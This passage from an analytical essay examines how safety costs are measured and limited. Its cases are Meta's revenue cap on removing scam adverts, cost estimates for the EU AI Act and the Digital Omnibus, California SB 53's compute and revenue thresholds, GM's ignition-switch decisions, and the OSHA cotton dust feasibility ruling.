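- **Replacement adverts.** When Meta blocks an advert, another advertiser can take its place. If the replacement pays 80% as much, Meta loses only 20 cents of each dollar, and a net loss of $135 million would be enough to block $675 million of scam adverts. That is 19% of the half-year's total.

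The last correction matters most, and it depends on whether Meta measured its losses before or after replacement. Even on the more generous assumption, the allowance would have left four-fifths of the income from higher-risk adverts untouched.

Meta's targets for reducing fraud have a similar weakness, because they are also shares of a growing total. Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue that came from prohibited adverts to 7.3% at the end of 2025, 6% a year later and 5.8% in 2027. In 2024 the share was 10.1%, or $16.6 billion. If revenue keeps growing by 22% a year, 5.8% in 2027 will be $17.4 billion. Meta could therefore meet its target while earning more from prohibited adverts than in 2024, although the number of such adverts might still fall if advertising prices had risen.

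### Income from fraud counted as a cost

When Meta bans a scammer, most of what it loses is the money the scammer would have spent on adverts. A limit on lost revenue therefore protects the income that the safeguard is supposed to remove. Anthropic would lose the same kind of revenue by cutting off customers who break its rules, whereas the cost of its weapons filter is chips and electricity.

A limit set as a share of total revenue has a perverse result, because the more a firm relies on scam adverts, the smaller the proportion of them it can remove. If scam adverts bring in a share *s* of a firm's revenue and the firm may lose no more than a share *m*, it can remove at most *m*/*s* of its scam income, ignoring any revenue from replacement adverts. With *m* at 0.15%, a firm that gets 1% of its revenue from scams can remove 15% of that income, while one that gets 10% can remove only 1.5%.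 A firm could remove all of it only if scams brought in no more than 0.15% of its revenue.

Meta's business in China shows how this works in practice. China bans Meta's platforms but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to foreigners, which brought Meta $18.4 billion in 2024. In May 2025, Meta's staff found that 800 Chinese advertising accounts had run $28 million of prohibited adverts in one month. More than three-quarters of the money came through accounts with special protection from enforcement. When a staff member asked whether Meta would punish the large agencies behind the accounts, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts that brought in only $2.8 million a month from the harmful adverts. Over six months, $28 million a month comes to $168 million, more than the worldwide allowance, while $2.8 million a month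 comes to about $17 million. Stone said the numbers in the document were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

Meta had already shown that it could do much more. In the second half of 2024 a special team cut prohibited adverts from 19% to 9% of Meta's revenue from China. On a year's revenue from China, that reduction is $1.8 billion, or 1.1% of Meta's total revenue. Meta then disbanded the team after input from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

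Lost revenue can't be the only reason for weak enforcement. Meta's users also faced an estimated 22 billion scam attempts a day that involved no paid adverts, such as fake dating profiles and messages from hacked accounts. Blocking these would have cost Meta little or no advertising income, yet in 2023 it mostly failed to act on the fraudsters' messages among them. Layoffs and a lack of investment in detection probably explain more of that failure than lost revenue does.

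### What the victims lose

The limit leaves out victims' losses, which fall outside Meta's accounts. Nobody has published a good worldwide estimate of the losses from scams on Meta's platforms, but the advertising income gives a rough lower bound. Scammers who pay for adverts expect to take more from victims than the adverts cost. If they are usually right, and Meta earns $7 billion a year from higher-risk adverts, victims lose more than that each year. The losses could be lower if some of the adverts were honest, or if many scammers paid with stolen money and so cared less about the price.

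Each dollar of fraud income that Meta gives up would save victims more than a dollar, unless the scammers reached them some other way. If the accounting includes victims, most of the $135 million is part of what scammers take from them, so losing it is not a cost. The remaining costs are staff, software, and the harm to honest advertisers whom Meta bans by mistake. Other honest advertisers would gain, because fraudulent bids raise the prices they pay in ad auctions.

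Narrower estimates of the losses are also large compared with the limit. Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution Taking On Meta’s Role* (2026), a press release by a law firm that represents the county, alleges that Meta contributed to more than $2.5 billion of losses for Californians in 2024, but doesn't separate the part that went through Meta. Meta's safety staff estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of successful scams in the United States. Scams on Meta may be smaller or larger than average, but a third of $2.5 billion is about $830 million a year, or $415 million in half a year. That is three times what the team could give up worldwide, and it covers only one state.

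Rules making Meta liable for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain would bring those losses into its accounts. One internal analysis estimated that such rules could cost the company as much as $9.3 billion, almost 70 times the limit.

### When a limit on lost revenue is reasonable

Wrongful bans do real harm, but they don't justify a fixed six-month allowance for lost revenue. A small shop that finds its customers through Instagram may lose most of its sales if software mistakes it for a scam. A software fault could also ban thousands of honest businesses overnight, and a sudden drop in revenue would be a useful warning. Meta could sensibly pause automatic bans for a day or two when losses exceed some level, so that people can check what went wrong.

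A limit meant to prevent mistaken bans should count only the revenue lost from honest advertisers. Suppose Meta starts banning advertisers at a lower threshold, and a quarter of the revenue it blocks comes from honest ones. If the $135 million limit counts all blocked revenue, the team can block only $101 million of fraud. If it counts only revenue from honest advertisers, the team can block $405 million of fraud, four times as much.

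Revenue is a poor measure even of the harm done by wrongful bans. Banning a shop that spends $500 a month on adverts hardly counts towards Meta's limit on lost revenue, however badly it hurts the owner, while banning one large advertiser could use up much of that limit. Meta would protect honest businesses better by limiting how many it wrongly bans and how long they wait for an appeal.

Meta could also reduce the harm of each mistake by asking suspicious advertisers to prove who they are. One supplier quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser for such checks. Suppose a check does $20 of harm to an honest advertiser and each missed fraud costs victims $1,000. By the earlier formula, Meta should check anyone whose chance of fraud exceeds about 2%, far below the 95% it requires for a ban.

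Meta considered verifying every advertiser but decided against it. It estimated that verification would cost about $2 billion and that it could also lose up to 4.8% of its revenue, or $7.9 billion at 2024 levels, from advertisers it would have to block. That 4.8% is 32 times the 0.15% limit, but some of it is again income from fraud. In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam adverts by as much as 29% in the places that required it. Stone called verification "not a silver bullet" and said that advertisers Meta considers verified now provide 70% of its revenue.

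Meta can warn investors about sudden losses of revenue, which answers the remaining argument for a revenue limit, that such losses upset a company's forecasts. A 2025 document records this worry. Meta already tells investors that action against illicit adverts reduces revenue and that the future effect "may be material".

### Fines that change the calculation

Tolerating some fraud made financial sense within Meta's own accounts. The company expected fines of up to $1 billion and, according to a November 2024 document, half a year's income from the riskiest scam adverts almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement".

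Taiwan changed that calculation by setting the fine per advert. Its regulators threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for each scam advert from an unverified advertiser. Meta earned about $342 million a year in Taiwan from adverts that broke Meta's rules, so 1,900 such fines would have equalled that income. Meta's staff calculated that the fines for defying the regulators would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan, and Meta complied. Taiwan collected only about $590,000 from Meta in 2025, less than Meta had been earning from those adverts in a day, which suggests that Meta complied mainly because of the fines it was threatened with, not those it paid.

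Taiwan's government says that scam adverts about investments fell by 96%, though it also introduced its own detection software and other measures. The worldwide benefit was smaller because Meta's software showed the blocked adverts to users in other countries, which recovered much of the revenue. A measure can therefore look cheap to Meta and effective to Taiwan partly because it moves the harm to people in other countries.

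On December 3, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam adverts, and it suggested advertiser verification as one remedy (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, which is 40 times the 0.15% limit. Based on Meta's 2025 revenue of nearly $201 billion, the maximum fine would be about $12 billion, more than a year's worldwide income from higher-risk scam adverts. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to an Associated Press report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

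American lawsuits could make Meta pay for some of the victims' losses directly. Santa Clara County, which sued in May 2026, is seeking restitution as well as penalties, and its complaint explicitly criticizes the revenue limit. In October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue over the adverts, according to the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*. In another case, Meta argues that its terms of service don't promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). No safeguard can stop every scam, but the limit concerned fraud that Meta could have stopped and might have left alone because of the revenue it would lose.

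In February 2026 the Stop Scams Caucus (2026), a bipartisan group of members of Congress, asked how much Meta invests in preventing scams. Meta could answer with a large and growing sum for staff and software without revealing how much fraud income those staff had to leave alone.

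## Compliance costs under AI law

Meta chose its own way to measure the cost of fighting fraud, but when a government makes a safety measure compulsory, the law determines what triggers the cost. The trigger may be a particular use of a model, the model itself or the size of the firm. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, ties its most extensive duties to particular uses, so the deployment is the natural unit for most of its costs. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, ties its duties to the model and the firm instead.

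### Duties that depend on the use

The AI Act's most extensive duties apply to "high-risk" systems, whose use could endanger people's safety or fundamental rights. ITIF (2021), an American think tank, lists the areas that the draft law covered, including education, hiring, access to financial services, law enforcement and border control. Only certain uses within each area count. In education, for example, the draft covered systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, according to CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). The duties therefore apply when a school uses a model to mark exams, but not when it uses the same model to draft lesson plans.

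The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, does most of the compliance work. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) lists requirements on training data, documentation, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and security. Before selling the system, the provider must also carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer duties, which include choosing trained staff to oversee it.

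The provider can pass its costs on through the price. Suppose it pays €23,000 to certify a hiring tool and sells the tool to 100 employers, so that each employer's share is €230. If every employer retrains the tool on its own data, each version may need its own certificate, which would raise the total to €2.3 million.

A use-based law can apply to a small company whose product affects many people. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) gives this as a reason not to exempt small providers, whose software may reach millions. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has also applied separate duties to general-purpose models. A developer bears the cost of these duties once per model, however many products other companies build on it.

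### The price of one high-risk system

In 2021 the European Commission published *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, a cost study by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) started with an imaginary system that cost €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks that each requirement would involve, estimated how many minutes each task would take, priced that time at €32 an hour, and added the cost of outside services and extra staff.

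| Requirement | Cost for one system |
| --- | --- |
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is 17% of the development cost. Experts the researchers consulted thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists, and doubling that rate would raise the share to 24%. But many companies already do some of this work. Allowing for that, the researchers estimated the cost in 2025 at €18,629, or 11%.

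Renda and colleagues call the €29,277 an annual cost but compare it with a one-off development cost. If a firm paid it every year, five years of use would cost about €146,000, or 86% of the development cost. But in their projections for the whole economy, they count it only once for every €170,000 that firms spend on AI, as if it were a one-off cost.

Certification costs extra. An outside examination of a single system would cost €16,800 to €23,000. The alternative is a quality management system, a set of procedures for checking all of a firm's products. Setting one up and taking the first product through it would cost €193,000 to €330,050, followed by €71,400 a year for audits and a full-time employee. These figures are from a health-software expert at Philips describing a medical-device company with 100 employees.

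The study left out fees for outside lawyers and the sales a company loses while it waits for certification. For a product with large sales, those lost sales could exceed all the costs in the table combined. The same can happen when a developer holds back a finished model.

### From €1 billion to €31 billion

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, published a much larger estimate. Mueller predicted in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that compliance would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%.

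The €31 billion almost certainly came from the study's projections. CEPS replied that Mueller seemed to have applied the 17% to all spending on AI, although the main duties covered only high-risk systems. Adding up the study's projections for 2021 to 2025 under different assumptions shows how much this choice affects the total.

| Assumptions | Cost in the EU over five years |
| --- | --- |
| All AI systems, fast market growth | €31.3 billion |
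| 35% of systems, fast growth | €11.0 billion |
| 10% of systems, fast growth | €3.1 billion |
| 10% of systems, fast growth, less work that firms do anyway | €2.4 billion |
| 10% of systems, slow growth, less work that firms do anyway | €1.0 billion |

All five rows start from €29,277 per system. Counting only 10% of systems instead of all of them divides the total by ten, while subtracting the cost of existing work lowers it by less than a quarter.

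Mueller objected that the 10% was arbitrary. He told Tech Monitor that sectors making up as much as 35% of the European economy were exposed, and that regulators could add to the list of high-risk uses. CEPS answered that the law covered specific applications, not whole sectors. The Commission put the share at 5% to 15% of AI applications. Nobody could measure the true share in 2021, but even a 35% share would give only about a third of Mueller's headline figure. Mueller himself said in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) that the debate "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk".

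However, the €2.4 billion figure that supports CEPS's side is too low because it leaves out certification. The study's five-year total is €4.4 billion when it includes an outside examination of each high-risk system.

Neither total includes the cost of quality management systems, although the draft required every provider of a high-risk system to have one. According to the article on ITIF's website, Commission staff said that including them would be "misleading", because most companies that make AI systems already have one. The total cost therefore depends on the number of firms as well as the number of systems. The Commission later estimated that up to 7,425 European companies might provide high-risk systems. At the study's prices, new quality management systems would cost €1.3 billion to €2.2 billion if all of these companies had to set one up, or €130 million to €220 million if one in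 ten did.

The totals also depend on the assumed size of a system. The study estimated the number of systems by dividing total AI spending by €170,000. One system that cost €17 million therefore counts as 100 systems and incurs €2.9 million in compliance costs, though much of the paperwork would not grow in proportion to the system's cost. If the average system cost €340,000 and still needed €29,277 of work, every total in the table would halve.

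The two sides also disagreed about work that firms would do without the law. A Commission official argued that companies must make their products accurate anyway to sell them. Mueller replied that this "undermines the need for the law". The official answered that safety and fundamental rights "cannot be left to the good will of companies". Both arguments are partly right. A company that already tests its hiring tool well incurs little extra cost under the law, but its applicants also gain little extra protection. Most of the cost and benefit come from companies that would otherwise skip the tests. An estimate that excludes existing work from the costs should therefore exclude it from the benefits too.

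Total compliance costs across the economy can also fall because firms abandon useful products. Some companies in the study said they might avoid making regulated systems. They would then spend nothing on compliance, but customers would lose any useful products the companies dropped.

The Commission's 2021 summary puts compliance costs at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, or at most 4% to 5% of investment in high-risk AI, with verification adding another 2% to 5%. These percentages are far below the study's 17%, mainly because the Commission assumed that companies already follow standard business practice. The summary does not specify whether the euro amount covers one year or several, but the 2025 staff document treats it as yearly.

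### One small firm's profit

Mueller also estimated that a small business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40% of its profits. The same sum is 4% of its turnover. CEPS thought he had probably added the study's highest set-up cost to one year's upkeep.

Those figures were for a company with 100 employees, while EU law defines a small business as having fewer than 50. For a company of 50, the study puts the first-year cost at €216,000 to €319,000, or €159,000 to €202,000 if it already has a quality management system. Mueller's percentage implies a yearly profit of about €1 million, so the first-year cost would be 16% to 32% of profit. From the second year, the €71,400 of upkeep would take about 7%. A one-off cost therefore looks much larger against one year's profit than against profit over the life of the product.

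### One system or fifty

The AI Act's duties begin with a deployment, but a firm can spread some of the resulting costs across all its deployments. The example below uses the study's lowest estimates for two firms that have no quality management system and whose AI systems each cost €170,000 to develop.

| First-year cost | Firm with one system | Firm with fifty systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting up quality management | €180,000 | €180,000 |
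| Running it for a year | €71,400 | €71,400 |
| Documents and review, €13,000 per system | €13,000 | €650,000 |
| The five requirements, €29,277 per system | €29,277 | €1,463,850 |
| Total | €293,677 | €2,365,250 |
| Total per system | €293,677 | €47,305 |
| Share of development cost | 173% | 28% |

The larger firm pays eight times as much in total but less than a sixth as much per system. With the study's highest estimates, the shares are 253% for the small firm and 44% for the larger one. A firm with fifty systems would probably need a more elaborate quality management system. If setting that up and running it cost five times as much, the larger firm's share in the table would rise from 28% to 40%, still far below the small firm's.

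In theory, the firm with one system could spend less on compliance by paying for an outside examination. Even if the examination cost €23,000, the firm's total would be €52,277, or 31% of the development cost. But the experts in the study said that certifiers rarely examine software this way, because they lack the expertise and can't test it exhaustively. The draft law would also still have required a quality management system.

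Sharing the cost of quality management would help small companies more, and participants in the study's workshop suggested platforms for doing this. If fifty firms with one AI system each could share a single quality management system, each would pay about €47,000 instead of €294,000. They would still need to agree on who is responsible when the shared system fails.

A small company can buy a certified system instead of developing one. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act*, Haataja and Bryson examined costs for providers and deployers and left the effect on the wider economy for later work. Company-level costs are the right basis for judging whether a particular company can stay in business, which an economy-wide total cannot show.

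### What the Digital Omnibus saves

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act before most of its high-risk duties took effect. The official compliance standards were late, and many countries had not named their regulators. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, has been in force since July 2026 and postpones the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) estimates savings of €297.2 million to €433.2 million across the whole EU economy in one year. The staff document breaks down the total.

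| Proposed change | Calculation | Saving per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ending the duty to ensure that staff understand AI | 222,750 firms × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Starting the high-risk duties later | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
| Supervising some AI systems centrally | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
| Simplifying documents for mid-sized firms | 1,250 firms × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
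| Ending registration of exempted systems | 1,485 firms × €100 | €0.15 million |

These estimates are for the proposal, before the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the final text, so they do not measure how much the law in force saves.

The largest saving comes from a duty to make sure that staff know enough about AI, which applied to every company using AI, not only those with high-risk systems. The Commission estimated that this cost each firm up to €1,000 a year beyond the training it would have provided anyway. A firm would hardly notice that sum, but across the economy it makes up between half and three-quarters of the promised savings. The estimate is also little more than a guess, since the main evidence was a survey with 44 responses in which large companies were overrepresented. If the cost were €100 per firm, the saving would be €22 million.

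Readers can easily credit this saving to the wrong measure. Eunews (2025) reported that simpler technical documents for smaller companies would save at least €225 million a year. The staff document attributes only €2.5 million to simpler documents, and adding its staff-training figure gives almost exactly €225 million. The European Commission has also advertised one-off savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, but that figure also covers its changes to data and cybersecurity law.

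The second-largest saving also comes from the survey. The Commission concluded from it that compliance would cost 34% more without official standards, and applied this increase to the yearly cost in its 2021 assessment. The saving lasts only until the standards are ready, although the staff document lists it as recurring. Postponement also harms the people the law protects, such as applicants whom a faulty hiring tool rejects. The Commission acknowledges that the delay could hold back the protection of fundamental rights and considers this proportionate, but it does not quantify the loss.

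Simpler quality management for small and medium-sized companies would reduce the largest fixed cost in the example above. The Commission estimates that about 7,000 more companies would qualify, but does not estimate the savings in euros. If each saved a quarter of the €180,000 set-up cost, the total would be €315 million. This is more than the low estimate for the whole package, though companies would save it only once.

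The other simplifications would extend to "small mid-caps", which Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda* defines as companies with up to 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million. These companies would save €2,000 per high-risk system, just over 1% of the €170,000 development cost of the study's system.

### California's two thresholds

SB 53 aims to prevent catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills more than 50 people, and does not cover most everyday uses of AI. Its first test is how much computation a developer used to train a model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the law, gives the threshold as more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer whose model exceeds this threshold must publish basic information about the model and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

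The second threshold, for firm size, is gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. A developer that passes both thresholds must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise its risk assessments for each new model, and regularly report to the state on risks from models it uses internally.

The California Senate Rules Committee's official analysis, *SB 53* (2025), estimates only public costs, such as about $2 million a year for the state's Department of Justice, and not what firms will pay. The law's sponsors argued that its demands are minimal compared with what large companies already do voluntarily. If so, the law would add little cost and little protection, as in the European dispute, except at companies that would otherwise stop those voluntary practices.

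The revenue threshold spares smaller firms the fixed costs of the additional duties. Suppose those duties cost $5 million a year. That would be 5% of revenue for a firm with $100 million in revenue, 1% for a firm at the $500 million threshold, and less than 0.01% for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. Lawmakers originally set the threshold at $100 million. According to a California Assembly analysis, they raised it to answer opponents' concerns and also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The higher threshold exempted mid-sized developers, and dropping the audits lowered costs for the largest ones too.

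A large developer that breaks the rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a firm at the threshold, but Anthropic took in $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter. The European draft allowed fines of up to €30 million or 6% of annual turnover, so the maximum could grow with the firm.

### Growing past the line, and getting round it

A fixed threshold gives firms just below it a reason to stay there. If crossing it adds the same $5 million of costs, a developer expecting $499 million in revenue would lose money by accepting another $2 million of business before the end of the year, and could sign the contract in January instead. Few fast-growing AI companies would turn away much business for this reason, because they would soon pass the threshold anyway.

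The law also classifies fast-growing developers late, because it uses the previous calendar year's revenue. A developer that reaches $500 million in March becomes a "large" developer only the next January, even if its revenue has risen to several billion by then.

SB 53 closes some ways of avoiding its duties and leaves others open.

| What a developer might do | Result under SB 53 |
| --- | --- |
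| Move its sales to a sister company | Closed, because the law adds the revenue of companies under common control |
| Split training into several stages | Closed, because later fine-tuning and other major changes count towards the total |
| Wait until training ends before complying | Closed, because the law covers a developer once it begins training with enough planned compute |
| Let an independent company sell the model | Partly open, because the seller's revenue doesn't count unless the firms share control |
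| Raise billions from investors before selling anything | Open for the additional duties, because investment isn't revenue |
| Train a very capable model with slightly less compute | Open |

The fifth row shows why revenue is a weak measure of what a firm can afford. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no customers could easily pay $5 million for safety work, but the law treats it more lightly than a firm with $600 million in sales and no profit.

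Modified models are harder to classify. Amodei's proposal for compulsory testing left open whether a customized model's compute should include the training of the original. SB 53 counts the compute for the original training and later changes together when it classifies a model, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the law's threshold. On the most natural reading, a company that downloads a frontier model and spends a few thousand dollars retraining it is not a frontier developer. This spares thousands of small firms the cost of compliance, though some of them may remove safeguards that the original developer was required to describe. If the original developer substantially modifies the model, it must publish a new report.

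Compute is also an imperfect guide to danger. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less compute, so a threshold that covers today's most capable models may miss equally dangerous ones later. Lawmakers acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller developers may eventually pose catastrophic risks. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, but it can only recommend changes. According to the Assembly's analysis, lawmakers removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions, so a new threshold would need new legislation.

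Europe's use-based rules create different incentives. A provider that pays compliance costs for each high-risk system has a reason to combine several uses into one system, or to describe a product so that it falls outside the high-risk list. The provider may also decide that a system used in a high-risk area is exempt because it performs only a narrow task, such as preparing files for a human decision. Under the 2024 Act, the provider must register such a system in an EU database, which helps regulators find doubtful claims. The Commission proposed to end this registration. It estimated that this would save each affected company €100, and the whole EU economy less than €150,000 a year.

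## Two older cases with known outcomes: a car part and cotton dust

Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties have not begun, so nobody can yet compare their predicted costs with their actual costs. Two older American cases allow that comparison. In the first, General Motors (GM) rejected a change to a car part that would have cost about a dollar per car. In the second, textile companies fought a limit on cotton dust up to the Supreme Court, then met it for less than a third of the predicted cost.

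### The ignition switch

From 2002, GM built several small cars, including the Saturn Ion and the Chevrolet Cobalt, with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A bump from the driver's knee or the weight of a heavy key ring could move the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash. GM admitted in a statement of facts, included in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015), that the switch had failed to meet its specification in tests before production and that the engineer in charge approved it anyway.

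GM's engineers first considered a remedy between November 2004 and March 2005. They rejected every option, including a stronger switch and a redesigned key, as not "an acceptable business case", on the grounds that each would take too long, cost too much and only partly solve the problem. The new key would have cost less than a dollar a car and prevented many of the shut-offs. GM instead asked dealers to tell customers to take unneeded items off their key rings, but did not send this advice to car owners, according to *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014), by the lawyer GM hired to investigate.

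The best-known figures come from emails that GM engineers exchanged in September 2005. According to a transcript in AllAboutLean's *Excerpt from GM Email on the GM Recalls* (2014), a stronger switch would cost about 90 cents more per car and need $400,000 of new tooling, while fewer warranty claims would save 10 to 15 cents per switch. Reuters (2014) reported that one engineer, John Hendler, wrote that GM would keep the old switch "until the piece cost can be eliminated or significantly reduced". Lori Queen, the executive responsible for small cars, replied, "I'm not sure it's ok to wait." At a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2015), Congresswoman Diana DeGette cited another GM document that put the cost of a fix at 57 cents.

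The email gives a volume of almost 500,000 switches. If that was one year's production, the cost after warranty savings looks like this:

| Accounting unit | Net cost of the stronger switch |
| --- | --- |
| One car, without tooling | 75 to 80 cents |
| One car, with tooling spread over one year | $1.55 to $1.60 |
| One car, with tooling spread over four years | 95 cents to $1 |
| The whole line of small cars, first year | $775,000 to $800,000 |
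| The whole line, each later year | $375,000 to $400,000 |
| GM, first year | Less than 0.001% of revenue |

The last row assumes only that GM's revenue exceeded $100 billion a year, which it comfortably did. GM could afford the switch in all of these units. But the engineers were asking whether the part would pay for itself, and they counted only savings on warranty claims as a benefit. No change that cost more than 15 cents could pass that test, and this one cost 90 cents, six to nine times what it would save.

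### What the switch cost in the end

GM began recalling the cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled 2.59 million of them, according to Bloomberg (2015). IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) gives 124 confirmed deaths and 275 serious injuries. GM acknowledged only 15 deaths, all in crashes where the switch may have kept the front airbags from opening.

GM paid $900 million to settle the criminal case, and CBS News reported that the recall had cost at least $1.3 billion by April 2014. Together, these come to at least $2.2 billion, or about $850 for every recalled car. That total excludes the hundreds of millions of dollars that GM's compensation programme had awarded to victims by the time of the settlement.

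A repair also became more expensive once the cars had left the factory. In October 2012 the engineer who had approved the switch estimated that replacing it would cost about $10 a car, or $15 million for 1.5 million cars. The $10 was about 11 times the 90 cents a car for a fix at the factory, but still far less than $850.

The dates don't support the claim that GM let 124 people die to save 90 cents a car. The index in the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations' *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) lists a September 2005 email chain with the subject line "No new Delta/Kappa ign switch for MY 08", meaning the 2008 model year. But the engineer in charge quietly authorized a stronger switch in April 2006, and GM stopped fitting the faulty one to new cars late that year. If the 90-cent switch was meant for 2008 models, it would have come too late for nearly all the cars built with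 the faulty one.

Refusing to change the key probably did more harm, because GM could have given new keys to people who already owned the cars. Its dealers offered a key insert that reduced the leverage of a heavy key ring, but only to customers who complained, and about 430 received one. GM redesigned the key for the 2010 Cobalt.

### What the engineers knew

Valukas (2014) told the US Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* that the engineers who rejected the early fixes did not realize that turning the key would disable the airbags. They thought the stalling only annoyed customers, so they judged the fixes as they would any convenience feature. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said Valukas had found no evidence that any employee traded safety against cost, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*.

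Valukas was not neutral, because his law firm also represented GM in the criminal settlement. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, accused him of leaving out evidence that GM's senior managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. The statement of facts supports him on the airbags but makes the engineers' ignorance harder to excuse. Some GM employees had understood since 2001 that a loss of electrical power would disable the airbags. The Cobalt's performance manager thought suddenly losing power steering and brakes was dangerous in itself, and wanted a remedy whatever it cost. Another manager kept the word "stall" out of a bulletin to dealers so that the regulator would not notice it. In GM's favour, the regulator had agreed that stalling was not always a safety defect.

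In 2005, GM should have weighed the cost of the part against the chance of preventing a death, and it could have done so without hindsight. If a life is worth $10 million, an 8% chance of preventing a single death among half a million new cars justifies spending $800,000 in the first year. Someone who knew only that these cars could lose their power steering at speed could reasonably have put the chance higher than that. The price of the part hardly mattered, because GM had classed the fault as an inconvenience and so left injuries to drivers out of its accounting entirely.

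By the spring of 2012, some GM staff knew that the switch could disable the airbags, yet GM took about 20 months to tell the regulator and the public. The criminal charges cover this later period, so the $900 million is a penalty for concealing a known danger, not for rejecting a fix to the switch in 2005.

The company that paid the penalty was also a different legal entity. The old GM went bankrupt in 2009, and the new GM took over the business while denying responsibility for what the old one had done. Shareholders who benefited from cheaper parts in 2005 mostly lost their investment before any of the costs came due. The prospect of a large penalty ten years later is a weak incentive for a firm that may not last that long.

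### An industry can afford what some of its firms cannot

In the cotton dust case, the unit that mattered was the industry, which is larger than a firm and smaller than the economy. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, set strict new limits on lead and cotton dust in 1978. American law requires OSHA to protect workers from such substances as far as is "feasible", but does not define the word. Employers argued that the limits would cost too much, and the courts had to decide who must be able to afford them.

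The usual test comes from *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (1980), a ruling on OSHA's lead limit by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. OSHA must reasonably estimate the cost and show that it is unlikely to threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure, but it does not have to show that every firm will survive. The judges relied partly on an earlier asbestos case, in which the same court said that a firm may be unable to pay because it has lagged behind its competitors in protecting workers. If OSHA had to set a limit that the weakest firm could afford, the employer who had spent least on safety would in effect set everyone's level of protection.

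A year later the cotton industry asked for a different test, under which OSHA would have to show that the benefits of the dust limit bore a reasonable relationship to its costs. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that test by five votes to three in *American Textile Mfrs. Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981). Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that "feasible" means capable of being done, and that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it put workers' health above every consideration except whether protecting it was achievable. OSHA therefore had to show that the industry could afford the limit, which the agency expected to cost $656.5 million in total, but it did not have to show that the benefits justified the cost.

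Justice Stewart dissented because he thought OSHA had not supported its cost estimate with enough evidence. He would have struck down the limit without deciding what "feasible" meant. Justice Rehnquist, joined by Chief Justice Burger, argued in a separate dissent that the word was so vague that Congress had unconstitutionally left the basic choice between health and cost to an agency. Stewart worried that OSHA's estimate was too low. It turned out to be far too high, but that doesn't answer his objection to the evidence OSHA had in 1978.

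An industry-wide test favors large firms whenever a rule has high fixed costs. Suppose an industry has five large firms and twenty small ones like the invented AI firms from the beginning, each paying $40 million a year for testing. Testing costs the industry $1 billion a year, or 1% of its $100.8 billion in revenue, but it costs each small firm its entire revenue. All twenty small firms would close. A court could well call the rule feasible anyway, because those firms make less than 1% of the industry's sales and five competitors would remain. The large firms might even gain by taking over the small firms' customers.

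The reference to competitive structure is supposed to limit this effect. If the industry had only one large firm and one small one, the same rule would create a monopoly and should fail the test. The test gives little guidance between these extremes because it doesn't specify how many competitors must survive.

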